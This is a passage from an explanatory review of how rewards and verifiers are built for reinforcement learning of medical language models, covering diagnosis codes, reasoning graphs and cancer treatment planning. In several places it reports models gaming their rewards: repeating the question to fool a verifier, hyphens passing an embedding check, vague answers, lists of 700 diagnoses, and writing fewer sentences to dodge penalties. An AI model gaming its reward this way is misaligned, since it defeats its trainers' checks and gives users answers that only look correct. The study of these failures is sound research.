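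Medical code systems allow partial credit. In ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, each code starts with a three-character category, and further characters add detail. *MTDiag* (2026), a diagnostic dataset, gives the example of a model that answers I21.0, a heart attack, when the reference is I21.02, which also specifies the artery, so the answer has the right category but lacks detail. *Dr. Assistant* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step scale from 1.0 down to 0.2, depending on the level at which the model's code and the reference code agree. The paper uses this scale to test models rather than train them, and a language model assigns the codes, so the check is not fully mechanical.

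Similar diagnoses can also have codes that are far apart. If the reference is pneumococcal pneumonia, which ICD-10 puts under J13, the incomplete answer "pneumonia" falls in a different category, because pneumonia without a named cause is under J18. Influenza is in the same wider group as both, so a scale based only on shared levels would give "influenza" as much credit as "pneumonia". *TrustMed-RL* (2026) first uses a model judge, which scores a full match 1.0, a core match 0.85 and a partial match 0.50. It uses a formal map of diseases only when the judge's score is below 0.85.

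Another option is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings. The verifier accepts an answer if its embedding is close enough to that of the reference. This method can match synonyms that share no words, but some of its errors are bizarre. In *MediX-R1*, Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) found that an embedding model built for medical text accepted a single hyphen as a match for "Renal artery".

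### What verifier errors do to training

The effect of such errors on the reward follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a share *p* of the model's answers is right. The verifier wrongly accepts a share *fp* of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share *fn* of the right ones. Then

mean reward = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp = fp + p × (1 − fp − fn)

The first term, *fp*, does not depend on the model's accuracy, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. The factor (1 − fp − fn) is a right answer's chance of passing minus a wrong answer's chance. If the verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, the factor is 0.7, so a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the mean reward by only 7 points. If the factor is zero, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers receive more.

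*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites error rates for two verifiers on the same mathematics test. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a factor of 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a factor of 0.50. In HuatuoGPT-o1's test, the language model did better than the rule-based checker, probably in part because a disease can be written in more ways than a number can.

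The formula also applies to test scores. If the verifier's error rates are both 5 per cent, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time will score 32 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time will score 86 per cent.

Random errors mostly slow training down. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), on programming tasks, the best test reward was 0.892 when both error rates were 5 per cent, 0.869 at 30 per cent and 0.851 at 40 per cent. Each setting had only one run, so small differences mean little. Other models may tolerate fewer errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which one model trained well with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of the questions, while another collapsed at 30 per cent.

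Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to cause them. When Qiu and colleagues used a small published verifier as the only reward, their model learned to repeat the question instead of answering it. For a question whose answer was Becker's nevus, a kind of birthmark, the verifier gave the repeated question 0.98 out of 1.

GRPO can amplify such a trick quickly because it gives rare successes extra weight. If one of eight answers repeats the question and earns 1, while the other seven are ordinary wrong answers and earn 0, the repeated question gets an advantage of +2.65. If the model ends up repeating every question, *p* falls to 0 and *fp* rises to 1, so the formula gives a mean reward of 1 even though no answer is right. Measuring *fp* on ordinary answers before training would not reveal this problem.

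Other systematic errors would still produce answers that look reasonable. A model would learn to leave out detail if the verifier rejected correct subtypes, and to be vague if the verifier accepted "lung disease" as a diagnosis. Consistent mistakes in the reference labels, like those in the medical calculators, would have a similar effect.

### Combining imperfect checks

One response is to combine several verifiers in the hope that they make different mistakes. MediX-R1, a model that answers questions about medical images, trains on a weighted sum of four rewards. It is rewarded for passing a yes-or-no check by a model judge, giving an answer whose embedding is close enough to the reference's, using the right format, and naming the type of image, such as an X-ray. The table gives average scores over 17 tests, about two thirds of them text only.

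| Reward, in addition to format | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.570 |
| Text matching | 0.562 |
| Embedding | 0.558 |
| Model judge | 0.572 |
| Judge and embedding | 0.589 |
| Judge, embedding and image type | 0.597 |

Training with text matching or the embedding alone left the model slightly worse than before, and training with the judge alone barely helped. The combination did better, though its score is the best of three weightings of the judge and the embedding that Mullappilly and colleagues tried. The other two scored 0.582 and 0.579, so the advantage over the judge alone may be as small as 0.007. Mullappilly and colleagues also used a checkpoint of each model from before reward hacking began, so the table does not show how much worse the models trained on a single reward might have become.

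Combining rewards reduces the gain from a trick but does not eliminate it. In the version with the judge and the embedding, the weights were 0.10 for format, 0.54 for the judge and 0.36 for the embedding. A hyphen that gets the full embedding reward but nothing from the judge scores 0.46, while an honest wrong answer may score just 0.10. The team therefore also cancelled the embedding reward for answers that were very short or mostly punctuation. The judge also wrongly accepted a sentence with a placeholder where the reference answer, "Lung", should have been.

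Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mix of multiple-choice questions, scored by letter, and written-answer questions, scored by the words shared with the reference answer. They expected the reliable multiple-choice rewards to steady the training. On multiple-choice tests, the model averaged 65.2 per cent before training, 69.8 after training on multiple choice alone, 68.3 after written answers alone and 72.4 after both. But the mixed set had 34,600 questions, about twice as many as either set alone, and the extra questions may explain the gain. Converting about half of the multiple-choice training questions to written form lowered the average from 69.8 to 66.5 per cent, and converting all of them lowered it to 63.1.

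The noisy reward barely improved written answers either. On 1,000 new questions without options, the model trained only on multiple choice scored 54.0 per cent and the mixed model scored 54.4. Replacing the word count with a model verifier raised the score to 60.1 per cent, but the average answer grew from about 7 tokens to 368. Qiu and colleagues suspect reward hacking, because GPT-4o graded the answers and tends to favour long ones. The longer answers could also be better, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

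### Rewarding a ranked list

Doctors who are unsure usually write a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained a model to write such lists with three different rewards. The first gives 1 if the reference diagnosis is anywhere on the list. The second gives 1 divided by its position, so second place earns 0.5. The third uses the same formula as the second but finds the reference with a model judge instead of text matching.

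| Reward | Reference on the list | Average of 1 ÷ position, × 100 | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.0% | 33.1 | 2.4 |
| Anywhere on the list | 56.6% | 40.3 | 5.9 |
| 1 ÷ position, text matching | 61.6% | 44.9 | 17.0 |
| 1 ÷ position, model judge | 60.9% | 48.7 | 4.5 |

None of these rewards penalises extra diagnoses after the right one. With several other starting models, the two rewards based on text matching produced lists averaging more than 700 items. When the team simplified the judge's instructions, the model learned to write vague or grouped answers, which received high rewards in training but lowered the position score from 48.7 to 26.2 in the final test.

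Lists can also be used to measure how often a single answer key is too strict. The team compared 1,149 of the model's lists with a version of MedQA in which experts had recorded every valid answer. The ordinary key had accepted 233 lists and rejected another 43 that contained a valid answer. If all 233 were valid, the key wrongly rejected 43 of 276 lists with a valid answer, or about 16 per cent. Better matching would not reduce this rate, because the missing answers were not in the key.

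*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) makes long lists costly. The model reads a pathology case, lists possible diagnoses and requests tests, and then gives a final diagnosis when the results arrive. If the right diagnosis is in position *i* on a list of *n*, then

reward = e^(−i/τ) ÷ (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

If the correct diagnosis is not on the list, the reward is 0. The rewards for the positions on a list add up to 1, so adding a diagnosis lowers the reward for the others. The setting τ controls how evenly the total is divided. For three diagnoses, the positions are worth 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06 when τ is 0.8, and 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15 when τ is 1.5. A correct diagnosis listed alone earns 1 at any τ.

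A low τ puts more weight on first place but barely discourages long lists. Extending the list from three diagnoses to ten lowers the weight on first place from 0.73 to 0.71 when τ is 0.8, but from 0.56 to 0.49 when τ is 1.5. The team therefore set τ to 0.8 for the first list, when the model had little information, and to 1.5 once test results were available. It compared this schedule with simpler rewards on 386 cases.

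| Reward | Right diagnosis on the first list | Right diagnosis ranked first after tests | Length of first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if anywhere on the list | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.7 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.3 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.4 |

With so few cases, differences of two or three points could be chance. The gain of nearly seven points in final diagnoses is more convincing, though oddly neither setting produced much of it alone. Three models graded these answers, and a human expert graded 50 of the cases as a check. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.72 for the first lists and 0.65 for the final diagnoses, where the graders had to distinguish closely related diseases.

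The same project also tests for answers that are too broad. Many published cases list the diagnoses that the pathologists considered and rejected. If the model's diagnosis matches the right one but also most of the rejected ones, the model loses 0.3. In the woman's case, "lung disease" would match both pneumonia and a collapsed lobe, while "pneumonia" would match only one. The test requires a record of the rejected diagnoses, which 384 of the 959 training cases had.

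### What a correct diagnosis leaves unchecked

Even with a perfect verifier, a model would earn rewards for favouring common diseases. If 70 of 100 patients with fever and an opacity have pneumonia, a model that diagnoses pneumonia in all of them gets a mean reward of 0.7 without distinguishing between patients. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Having the model rank its diagnoses helps only a little because, as Taveekitworachai and colleagues point out, a ranked list shows their order but not how much more likely one is than the next. For example, the first might have a likelihood of 50 per cent and the others might be much less likely.

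A diagnosis also doesn't show what reasoning led to it. Liu and colleagues note that several valid justifications can support one medical decision, so there is often no single true reasoning path. A verifier therefore can't simply compare the model's argument with one stored argument, as it compares the diagnosis with one stored name.

For example, a model can correctly diagnose the woman with pneumonia and earn a reward of 1, even if it wrongly places the opacity in her left lung and treats her normal blood pressure as a sign of infection. A radiologist's report could reveal the first error, but her recorded blood pressure would not reveal the second, because the model has the reading right and only misinterprets it.

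## Checking the inference from findings to diagnosis

A model that treats the woman's normal blood pressure as a sign of infection makes a wrong inference from a finding to a diagnosis. The most important inference in her case is that an opacity with fever makes pneumonia more likely than a collapsed lobe.

The finding and the diagnosis are each easier to check than the inference between them. Suppose a model infers from a lung opacity that a 72-year-old woman has pneumonia. A verifier can compare the opacity with the radiologist's report and the diagnosis with a later test, but neither comparison shows whether the opacity supports the diagnosis. "She is 72, therefore she has pneumonia" is a poor argument even if both statements are true. A careful inference from the opacity to pneumonia was reasonable on the day she arrived, even if a biopsy later shows cancer.

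Doctors also seldom write down how they got from the findings to the diagnosis, and even when one does, another could diagnose pneumonia through different but equally sound reasoning. Developers who want to reward good inferences therefore have to create their own reference, and they have mostly used language models or databases of medical facts to do so.

### Turning an argument into a graph

*MedCEG* (Mu, Gu et al., 2025) built references for about 10,000 difficult cases from exam questions and published case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question and wrote a rationale. Three other models then broke the rationale into subject-relation-object triplets, such as "fever, suggests, infection". The team kept the triplets that at least two of the three models extracted.

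The triplets form a graph with arrows from subjects to objects. A language model picks the concept in the graph closest in meaning to the known answer. From there, a program follows the arrows backwards and collects every link that leads to the diagnosis. It then removes shortcuts so that each step stays explicit. For example, if the graph contains fever → infection → pneumonia, the program deletes any direct arrow from fever to pneumonia.

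The backward walk can lose important evidence. The instructions for extracting triplets include a sample result with twelve triplets, about a 65-year-old woman who has a hard lump in her breast and a biopsy that confirms cancer. Applying the published algorithm to these triplets by hand leaves only two, "patient undergoes biopsy" and "biopsy confirms cancer". The algorithm drops the lump because no arrow leads from it to the diagnosis. The models are also instructed to add essential procedures that the rationale leaves out, such as a biopsy, so one of the two remaining triplets may be missing from the rationale.

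The comparison with a collapsed lobe could be lost in the same way. The statement "Normal lung volume argues against collapse" has an arrow to collapse, not to pneumonia. Unless another link connects the two diseases, tracing the arrows back from pneumonia will miss this statement, and the reference will omit why pneumonia is the better explanation.

### Scoring the links

During training, a language model turns the trained model's reasoning into a graph too. A program matches the two graphs by embedding similarity, so the wording can differ, and calculates three scores:

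node coverage = average similarity of each reference concept to the closest concept in the model's graph

structural correctness = reference links found in the model's graph ÷ all reference links

chain completeness = links in the largest connected group of recovered reference links ÷ all reference links

Suppose the woman's reference has four links:

fever → infection → fluid in the air sacs → opacity → pneumonia

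The model writes that her fever suggests an infection, that infection can fill the air sacs with fluid, and that the opacity points to pneumonia. It leaves out that the fluid causes the opacity. It recovers three of the four links, so structural correctness is 3/4. The links from fever to infection and from infection to fluid connect, but the link from opacity to pneumonia isn't connected to them, so chain completeness is 2/4. All five concepts appear, so node coverage is 1.

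Mu and colleagues weight these scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.3 for structure and 0.2 for the chain. The reasoning reward is therefore 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.825. In the total reward, reasoning has a weight of 0.3, the right answer 0.6 and the format 0.1, so this response receives about 0.95.

With these weights, a well-formatted right answer always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.4, so the two cannot tie as they could under ChestX-Reasoner's reward. The reasoning reward still matters when several answers are all right or all wrong.

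All three scores measure how much of the reference the model recovers, so extra links do not lower them. If the model added that the woman's normal blood pressure suggests infection, it would still score 0.95.

### Where the reference gets its authority

No doctor approved the links in these graphs. Gemini had up to four attempts at each question, and the team kept the first response with the right final answer. If a bad argument happened to end in the right diagnosis, its links became part of the reference. Gemini does much better than guessing, but even blind guesses on a question with four options would produce an accepted rationale 68 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

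The reference reasoning was tested only by its final answer, and the vote among three models doesn't fix this. The vote helps establish that a link is in Gemini's rationale, but not that the link is medically sound. The process reward is therefore less independent of the outcome than it looks.

Mu and colleagues compared 1,000 rationales with the papers that originally described the cases. A language model judged that the rationales contained, on average, 82 per cent of the key evidence in those papers. This is encouraging, but it measures what Gemini left out rather than what it got wrong. The team acknowledges that a flawed graph could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

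### A sound argument with a low score

Suppose another answer notes that the woman's lung has kept its normal volume and that nothing has shifted towards the opacity, as it often would if a lobe had collapsed. It concludes that collapse is unlikely and that, given her fever, pneumonia is the best explanation. This is arguably the better argument because it addresses the alternative diagnosis.

It contains none of the four reference links, so structural correctness and chain completeness are both 0. It mentions fever, opacity and pneumonia. If the two missing concepts each have a similarity of 0.5 to their closest match, node coverage is 4/5, the reasoning reward is 0.4 and the total is 0.82.

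If the other three answers in the group each get a reward of 0.95, GRPO gives this one an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. This answer would get the same −1.73 if it were the only wrong one of the four. Training would therefore make a sound argument less likely because it differed from Gemini's.

Consistent with this explanation, performance collapsed when Mu and colleagues based the reward on the full graphs instead of only the links that lead to the diagnosis. They suspect that too much supervision stifled the model's exploration. A longer reference also contains more links that a sound alternative line of reasoning could lack.

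Developers could collect several arguments for each case and score the model against the closest one. That would help when the model used a line of reasoning that somebody had anticipated, but it would multiply the work, especially if doctors wrote the arguments.

### What the graph reward added

MedCEG started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on reasoning text written from the graphs, then applied GRPO with the full reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

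| Test | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 61.6 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| MedBullets, five options | 44.5 | 59.1 | 63.6 |
| MedCase, open-ended | 16.8 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| MMLU, health | 73.0 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 51.7 | 57.8 | 62.2 |
| DiagnosisArena | 35.6 | 47.5 | 50.2 |

The scores on individual tests are more reliable than the paper's averages. The paper reports averages of 58.59 for the first three tests and 64.09 for the other three, but the model's scores average 56.87 and 64.52.

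Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on all six tests, and GRPO then added between 0.7 and about 4.5 points. The team also trained a version without the reasoning reward and reports that it improved only marginally on the fine-tuned model, which suggests that the graph reward contributed to GRPO's gains. Removing chain completeness alone lowered average accuracy by 1.97 points on the first three tests and 1.31 on the others, more than removing either of the other two scores. This effect is surprisingly large for a component that makes up at most 0.06 of the total reward, and some of it may be variation between training runs.

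Higher accuracy doesn't show that the links improved. AlphaMed, which learned from answer letters alone, also scored 75.4 on MedQA and did better than MedCEG on MMLU-Pro. Mu and colleagues therefore had three language models rate the reasoning behind 2,000 correct answers from each of five models. They rated it on five criteria, each worth up to two points. MedCEG averaged 8.64 out of 10, and the next best model averaged 7.89. AlphaMed scored 0.98 out of 2 for logical coherence.

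Human experts also rated 500 of these responses. In 73.6 per cent of cases, their scores were within half a point of the language models' average, but the paper does not report which model the experts preferred.

Even an expert rating can miss a faulty inference. In one printed case, a man's hands developed white papules in water, and the examination found them on the thenar eminence, the pad of the palm below the thumb. MedCEG's response gave, as a reason against one option, that the case did not specifically involve the palms. An expert still gave the response full marks on all five criteria, including faithfulness to the evidence.

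### Crediting steps that leave the reference

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, tried to accept more than one way of reasoning to the right answer. Their method, MRPO, trains models to answer open-ended questions about medical images. GPT-5-mini receives the right answer and a reference argument, then marks whether each sentence of the model's reasoning agrees with the reference argument (gold alignment) and whether it helps to reach the right answer (answer contribution). A sentence is valid if it meets either criterion.

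MRPO also changes where the penalties fall. If the final answer is wrong, valid sentences receive a positive advantage. An invalid sentence in position *k* of *K* receives

advantage = −e^(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1)) × |A|

where *A* is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole response. In a chain of five sentences, an invalid opening sentence gets 2.72 times the ordinary penalty and an invalid last sentence gets 1 times. A model that reads the woman's film correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion would be rewarded for the reading and penalised for the conclusion. If the answer is right, all sentences share the same advantage, as in ordinary GRPO.

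The argument from normal lung volume would probably do better here than under MedCEG's reward, since it supports the right answer. But GPT-5-mini is also instructed to credit any sentence that simply names that answer. "This is pneumonia" would pass even before the model had mentioned any evidence. So would "the opacity in her left lung indicates pneumonia", although the opacity is in her right lung. That sentence fails gold alignment because it gives the wrong side, but it names the right disease, and a sentence needs to meet only one criterion. The judge gives no credit for pure repetition, but a model could still earn credit by attaching the diagnosis to each new observation.

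A medical student marked 355 sentences using the same criteria as GPT-5-mini and agreed with it on 84.8 per cent (Cohen's kappa 0.71). This shows that GPT-5-mini applies the criteria much as a person would. It doesn't test whether the criteria identify sound inferences, because the student was following them too.

The leniency also complicates the paper's main finding, that errors early in the reasoning tend to lead to wrong answers. Naming the correct diagnosis is the easiest way to pass the check, and a chain that ends in a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to have named the correct one. Some of the relationship between invalid sentences and wrong answers therefore comes from how validity is measured.

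Across eight tests, MRPO's average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than GRPO's, depending on the starting model. The GRPO versions used the same sentence marks in their reward, so this comparison measures the effect of moving the penalties, not of checking the sentences. Each version had only one training run.

The change in the reasoning was larger. Before training, 58.6 per cent of first errors came in the first 40 per cent of the chain. The share fell to 21.6 per cent with GRPO and 13.4 per cent with MRPO. GPT-5-mini was the judge both in training and in this evaluation. When Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the evaluation instead, the shares were 24.1 per cent with GRPO and 19.4 per cent with MRPO. The improvement remained, but MRPO's advantage over GRPO shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7.

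They also tried a fixed penalty for each invalid sentence, regardless of where it appeared. The model learned to write only 1.4 sentences on average, which reduced its chances of being penalized.

### Chains from a medical knowledge graph

Links can also be taken from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as connections between concepts. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used one called PrimeKG to write reasoning chains for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o picked out the medical concepts in a question and its known answer, and a program found the shortest paths between them. GPT-4o then selected the most relevant paths and wrote an explanation from them. One path, for example, went from difficulty walking to ataxia, a loss of coordination, and then to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour.

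Each link in such a path has a source outside the language model, which is an advantage over Gemini's rationales. But the search starts with the right answer, so it will find a path to that answer if the graph has one. It might find an equally short path to a wrong answer, since a graph of lung disease would presumably connect an opacity to collapse as well as to pneumonia.

Translating a patient's findings into the graph's concepts can also lose detail. In the same example, swelling of both optic discs, where the optic nerves enter the eyes, became "Abnormality of the optic disc". The swelling can be a sign of raised pressure in the skull, but the broader term also covers many conditions unrelated to pressure.

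In the final filter, the team again relied on the outcome, keeping a chain only if GPT-4o could reach the known answer from it. About 32,000 of 45,000 chains remained. Doctors from seven specialties then compared some of the explanations with those from HuatuoGPT-o1 and generally preferred the graph-based ones. They chose between whole explanations, so their preference doesn't show that each link was correct.

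Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, turned paths into a reward. They trained a model on multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from paths through a medical graph, so each question came with a reference path. The reward depends on coverage, the share of the words for the path's concepts that appear in the model's reasoning:

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two words match, up to a maximum of 1.5

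The relations between the concepts don't count. "The opacity suggests pneumonia" and "the opacity rules out pneumonia" earn the same path reward.

A right answer adds only 0.1 to the total, and a wrong one subtracts 1. Ignoring a penalty for repetition, a wrong answer that mentions every concept scores 0.5, while a right answer that mentions none scores 0.1. The team sampled only two answers per question. When their scores differ, GRPO gives +1 to the higher and −1 to the lower, however small the gap, so with this pair it would reinforce the wrong answer.

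On test questions from the same kind of graph, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.2 per cent with the path reward and 79.5 per cent without it. When Kansal and Jha combined the path reward with an ordinary reward for right answers, without the heavy penalty for wrong ones, accuracy was 68.0 per cent, lower than the 70.9 per cent before reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on how the rewards are combined.

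*Lung-R1* (2026) avoids the single reference path in one part of its reward. It splits the model's reasoning into claims and checks them against a graph of lung disease:

graph reward = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) ÷ all claims

Any line of reasoning can score well if the graph supports its claims. However, padding can inflate the reward, as it can with ChestX-Reasoner's factuality score. Textbook facts about pneumonia would raise the reward even if they didn't help explain the woman's illness.

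### What a general fact says about one patient

A graph can confirm that pneumonia causes opacities, but not that pneumonia caused this woman's opacity. In one of Kansal and Jha's own questions, for example, a man with a bowel tumour has low antibody levels. The answer key attributes this to protein loss through the gut, due partly to overactivity of complement, a group of immune proteins. That connection may well hold in some patients, but this man's complement levels are normal, so his results give no evidence of it.

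Another question concerns a 17-year-old girl with bone cancer in her leg, whose doctors want to help her regain weight and muscle. The reference path goes from her cancer through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide to pregnancy and an anabolic steroid. The question mentions neither brain tumours nor hydroxycarbamide. The trained model picked the right answer without mentioning them, but omitting them would have lowered its path reward.

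To compare two diagnoses, a doctor needs to know how much more often a finding occurs with one than with the other. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | pneumonia) ÷ P(finding | collapse)

Suppose that, before any findings are considered, pneumonia is twice as likely as a collapsed lobe in patients like the woman. If 90 per cent of patients with either condition have an opacity, the opacity leaves the odds at 2 to 1. If 80 per cent of those with pneumonia have a fever, but only 20 per cent of those with a collapsed lobe, her fever raises the odds to 8 to 1. These numbers are invented, but a verifier would need real ones to check the claim that pneumonia is more likely. A link such as "pneumonia causes fever" doesn't supply them, and it would look the same in the graph if fever were just as common with a collapsed lobe.

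## Treatment and advice with several defensible answers

Even if a calculation using Bayes' rule and real numbers showed that the 72-year-old woman almost certainly had pneumonia, her doctor would still have to choose an antibiotic and decide whether to admit her and whether to order a CT scan. A verifier can compare a model's advice on each decision with what the doctor did, but the model may still be right if the two differ.

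### Why one recorded answer is not enough

Competent doctors disagree about some decisions. The woman's CURB-65 score of 2 puts her at moderate risk, so one doctor might admit her and another might send her home and see her again the next day. Doctors also disagree when they grade a model's advice. In *Performance of large language models in urological decision support*, two experts marked the same answers about kidney stones, and their agreement before discussion was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.28 to 0.32). In *CDTD-Agent*, thirty senior clinicians rated recommendations for one patient with diabetes on eight dimensions. Their agreement ranged from 0.045 to 0.771, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about whether the Western medical treatment was appropriate, so treatment is not always the most disputed part of a case.

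Other decisions depend on what the patient wants. A CT scan might reveal a small cancer behind the woman's pneumonia, but it would also expose her to radiation and could turn up harmless spots that need further tests. Whether the scan is worthwhile depends partly on how much she minds not knowing, which her chart probably doesn't record. Doctors can still agree on how to handle such wishes. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared physicians with three unadapted language models on 44 invented cases, including some about patients' preferences and refusals of treatment. The physicians agreed well with each other (kappa 0.77), and so did the models (0.73), but the models' agreement with the physicians' consensus was only 0 to 0.32. Agreement among several models is therefore poor evidence that doctors would give the same advice.

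Finally, nobody observes the outcome of the option not taken, so the woman's recovery on one antibiotic wouldn't show that it was the better choice.

These problems need different remedies. Asking more doctors shows how far they disagree, but even if ten doctors all favour admission, a verifier can't use their answers to determine whether the woman would accept it. She would have to be asked. Her answer wouldn't show which drug works better, which researchers have to find out by comparing groups of similar patients who received different treatments, ideally in a randomised trial.

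### One oncologist's decision as the reference

*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* describes a model trained with doctors' recorded decisions as the reference, even though other treatments may also be defensible. The team, at the University of California, San Francisco, used the records of 950 adults with colon cancer: 665 for training, 143 for choosing between versions of the model and 142 for testing. GPT-5.2 read the oncologists' notes and extracted each patient's first treatment and the documented reasons for it. The team excluded patients in clinical trials and those whose notes did not name a definite treatment.

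The model in training, called the agent, starts with a one-line summary of the patient. It has five turns to ask for facts from the hidden record, such as a gene mutation or a kidney test, and then recommend a treatment. It can ask several questions in one turn, but a program rejects any that ask for a judgement, such as whether the patient is fit for chemotherapy. An embedding model answers the rest by returning the closest entry in the record. If the record doesn't contain the requested fact, the agent receives a different entry and has to notice the substitution.

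After the last turn, GPT-5.2 acts as a model judge. It sees the whole exchange and the oncologist's decision, and gives three whole-number scores from 0 to 5. The information score reflects whether the agent gathered what it needed without unnecessary questions. The regimen score compares its choice of drugs with the oncologist's, and the reasoning score reflects how well it connected the evidence to that choice. The reward is

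reward = (information + regimen + reasoning) ÷ 15 − 0.2 if the agent made a format error − 0.4 if it recommended nothing in time

The agent can incur each penalty only once per case. The judge ignores doses and uses roughly this scale for the regimen:

| Score | Recommended regimen |
|---|---|
| 5 | The oncologist's own regimen, clearly supported by the evidence |
| 4 | The same or an equivalent regimen, with minor differences |
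| 3 | The same or an equivalent regimen, but with a missing component, weak support or slightly poor timing |
| 2 | The right class of treatment, but not an equivalent regimen |
| 1 | The wrong class of treatment |
| 0 | No recommendation, or a dangerous one |

This scale is more lenient than comparing names, because the judge treats some different regimens as equivalent, such as the chemotherapy combinations FOLFOX and CAPOX. But a regimen can be defensible without being equivalent to the oncologist's. A doctor might reasonably choose a gentler treatment for a frail patient, and that choice could score 2 or even 1.

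### Equal totals, different answers

Suppose one agent scores 4 for information, 3 for regimen and 5 for reasoning, and another scores 5, 2 and 5. Both total 12, so without penalties both get a reward of 0.8. GRPO uses only this total, so it gives them the same advantage.

The team therefore also tried Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which calculates a GRPO-style advantage separately for each score, then adds the results. The format and completeness checks also each get their own normalised term. The next table works through an invented group of four answers, with no penalties.

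| Answer | Information, regimen, reasoning | Reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 5 | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 5, 2, 5 | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 4, 2, 5 | 0.73 | −1.73 | −1.58 |
| D | 5, 2, 5 | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.42 |

For answer A, the information score contributes −1 and the regimen score +1.73, which gives +0.73. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch without changing their order. A gets the higher advantage because its regimen score is rare in this group, whereas half the answers have the top information score. This does not reflect a judgement that the regimen matters more. If the group contained only A and B, the differences between their scores would cancel, and GDPO would also give them equal advantages.

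It is also unclear whether A should rank above B. B gathered information perfectly, reasoned as well as A, and recommended a different drug combination of the right class. If that combination was defensible, B may be the better answer.

### What the colon cancer model learned

The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and tested it three times on each of the 142 test patients.

| Model | Mean reward | Information | Regimen | Reasoning | Recommended in time |
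|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.339 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% |
| Llama with GRPO | 0.571 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% |
| Llama with GDPO | 0.609 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.512 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% |

Training with GDPO raised the reward by 80 per cent, with gains in all three scores, and left it 19 per cent higher than GPT-5.2's. Much of what the smaller model learned was to make a recommendation within five turns. GPT-5.2 failed to do so in 17 per cent of attempts, and it asked about 38 questions per patient, compared with 11 for the GDPO model. The penalty for missing recommendations accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.10 gap in reward, so the lead over GPT-5.2 means less than it seems to. A missing recommendation should also score 0 for the regimen. If the judge always applied that rule, GPT-5.2 averaged about 3.25 for the regimens it did recommend,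 against 3.49 for the GDPO model.

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is also uncertain, because the team ran each kind of training only once. GDPO did much better with a Qwen model (0.343 against 0.199), but GRPO did slightly better with a GLM model (0.531 against 0.511). On the test patients, the Llama model went from asking 9 questions per case to 4 with GRPO and 11 with GDPO.

Four oncologists worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules and averaged 2.91 for the regimen, compared with 3.38 for the GDPO model on those cases. The oncologists always answered in time, so lateness doesn't explain their score. They saw only the reconstructed record, so they may have lacked something the treating doctor knew, but they probably also made some different choices that were just as reasonable. The model's higher score shows that it is good at predicting what the San Francisco oncologists prescribed,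 but not that its patients would live longer or have fewer side effects, because the simulation contains no outcomes.

The team used recorded decisions because doctors often depart from guidelines to suit a particular patient, and a model that learns from their decisions could learn when to do so. (Another project, GatorOnco, rewards agreement with guidelines.) But records from many oncologists mix several styles of practice. Some doctors gather more information before deciding, and some accept more side effects for a stronger treatment. The team compared the model's lead over GPT-5.2 across the patients of three oncologists and found no detectable difference, although each oncologist had treated different patients. Another weakness is that GPT-5.2 extracted the references, judged the answers and competed in the test, where it received the highest reasoning score.

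### Scoring against a panel

If one doctor's choice is too narrow a reference, developers can ask several doctors. Medical schools already do this with script concordance tests. A typical question describes a patient, proposes a plan and adds a new fact, and the student says how the fact changes the plan. As Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain, the tests are for ambiguous situations, and the score reflects how closely the student's judgements agree with those of an expert panel. A common rule is

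credit = experts who chose this option ÷ experts who chose the most popular option

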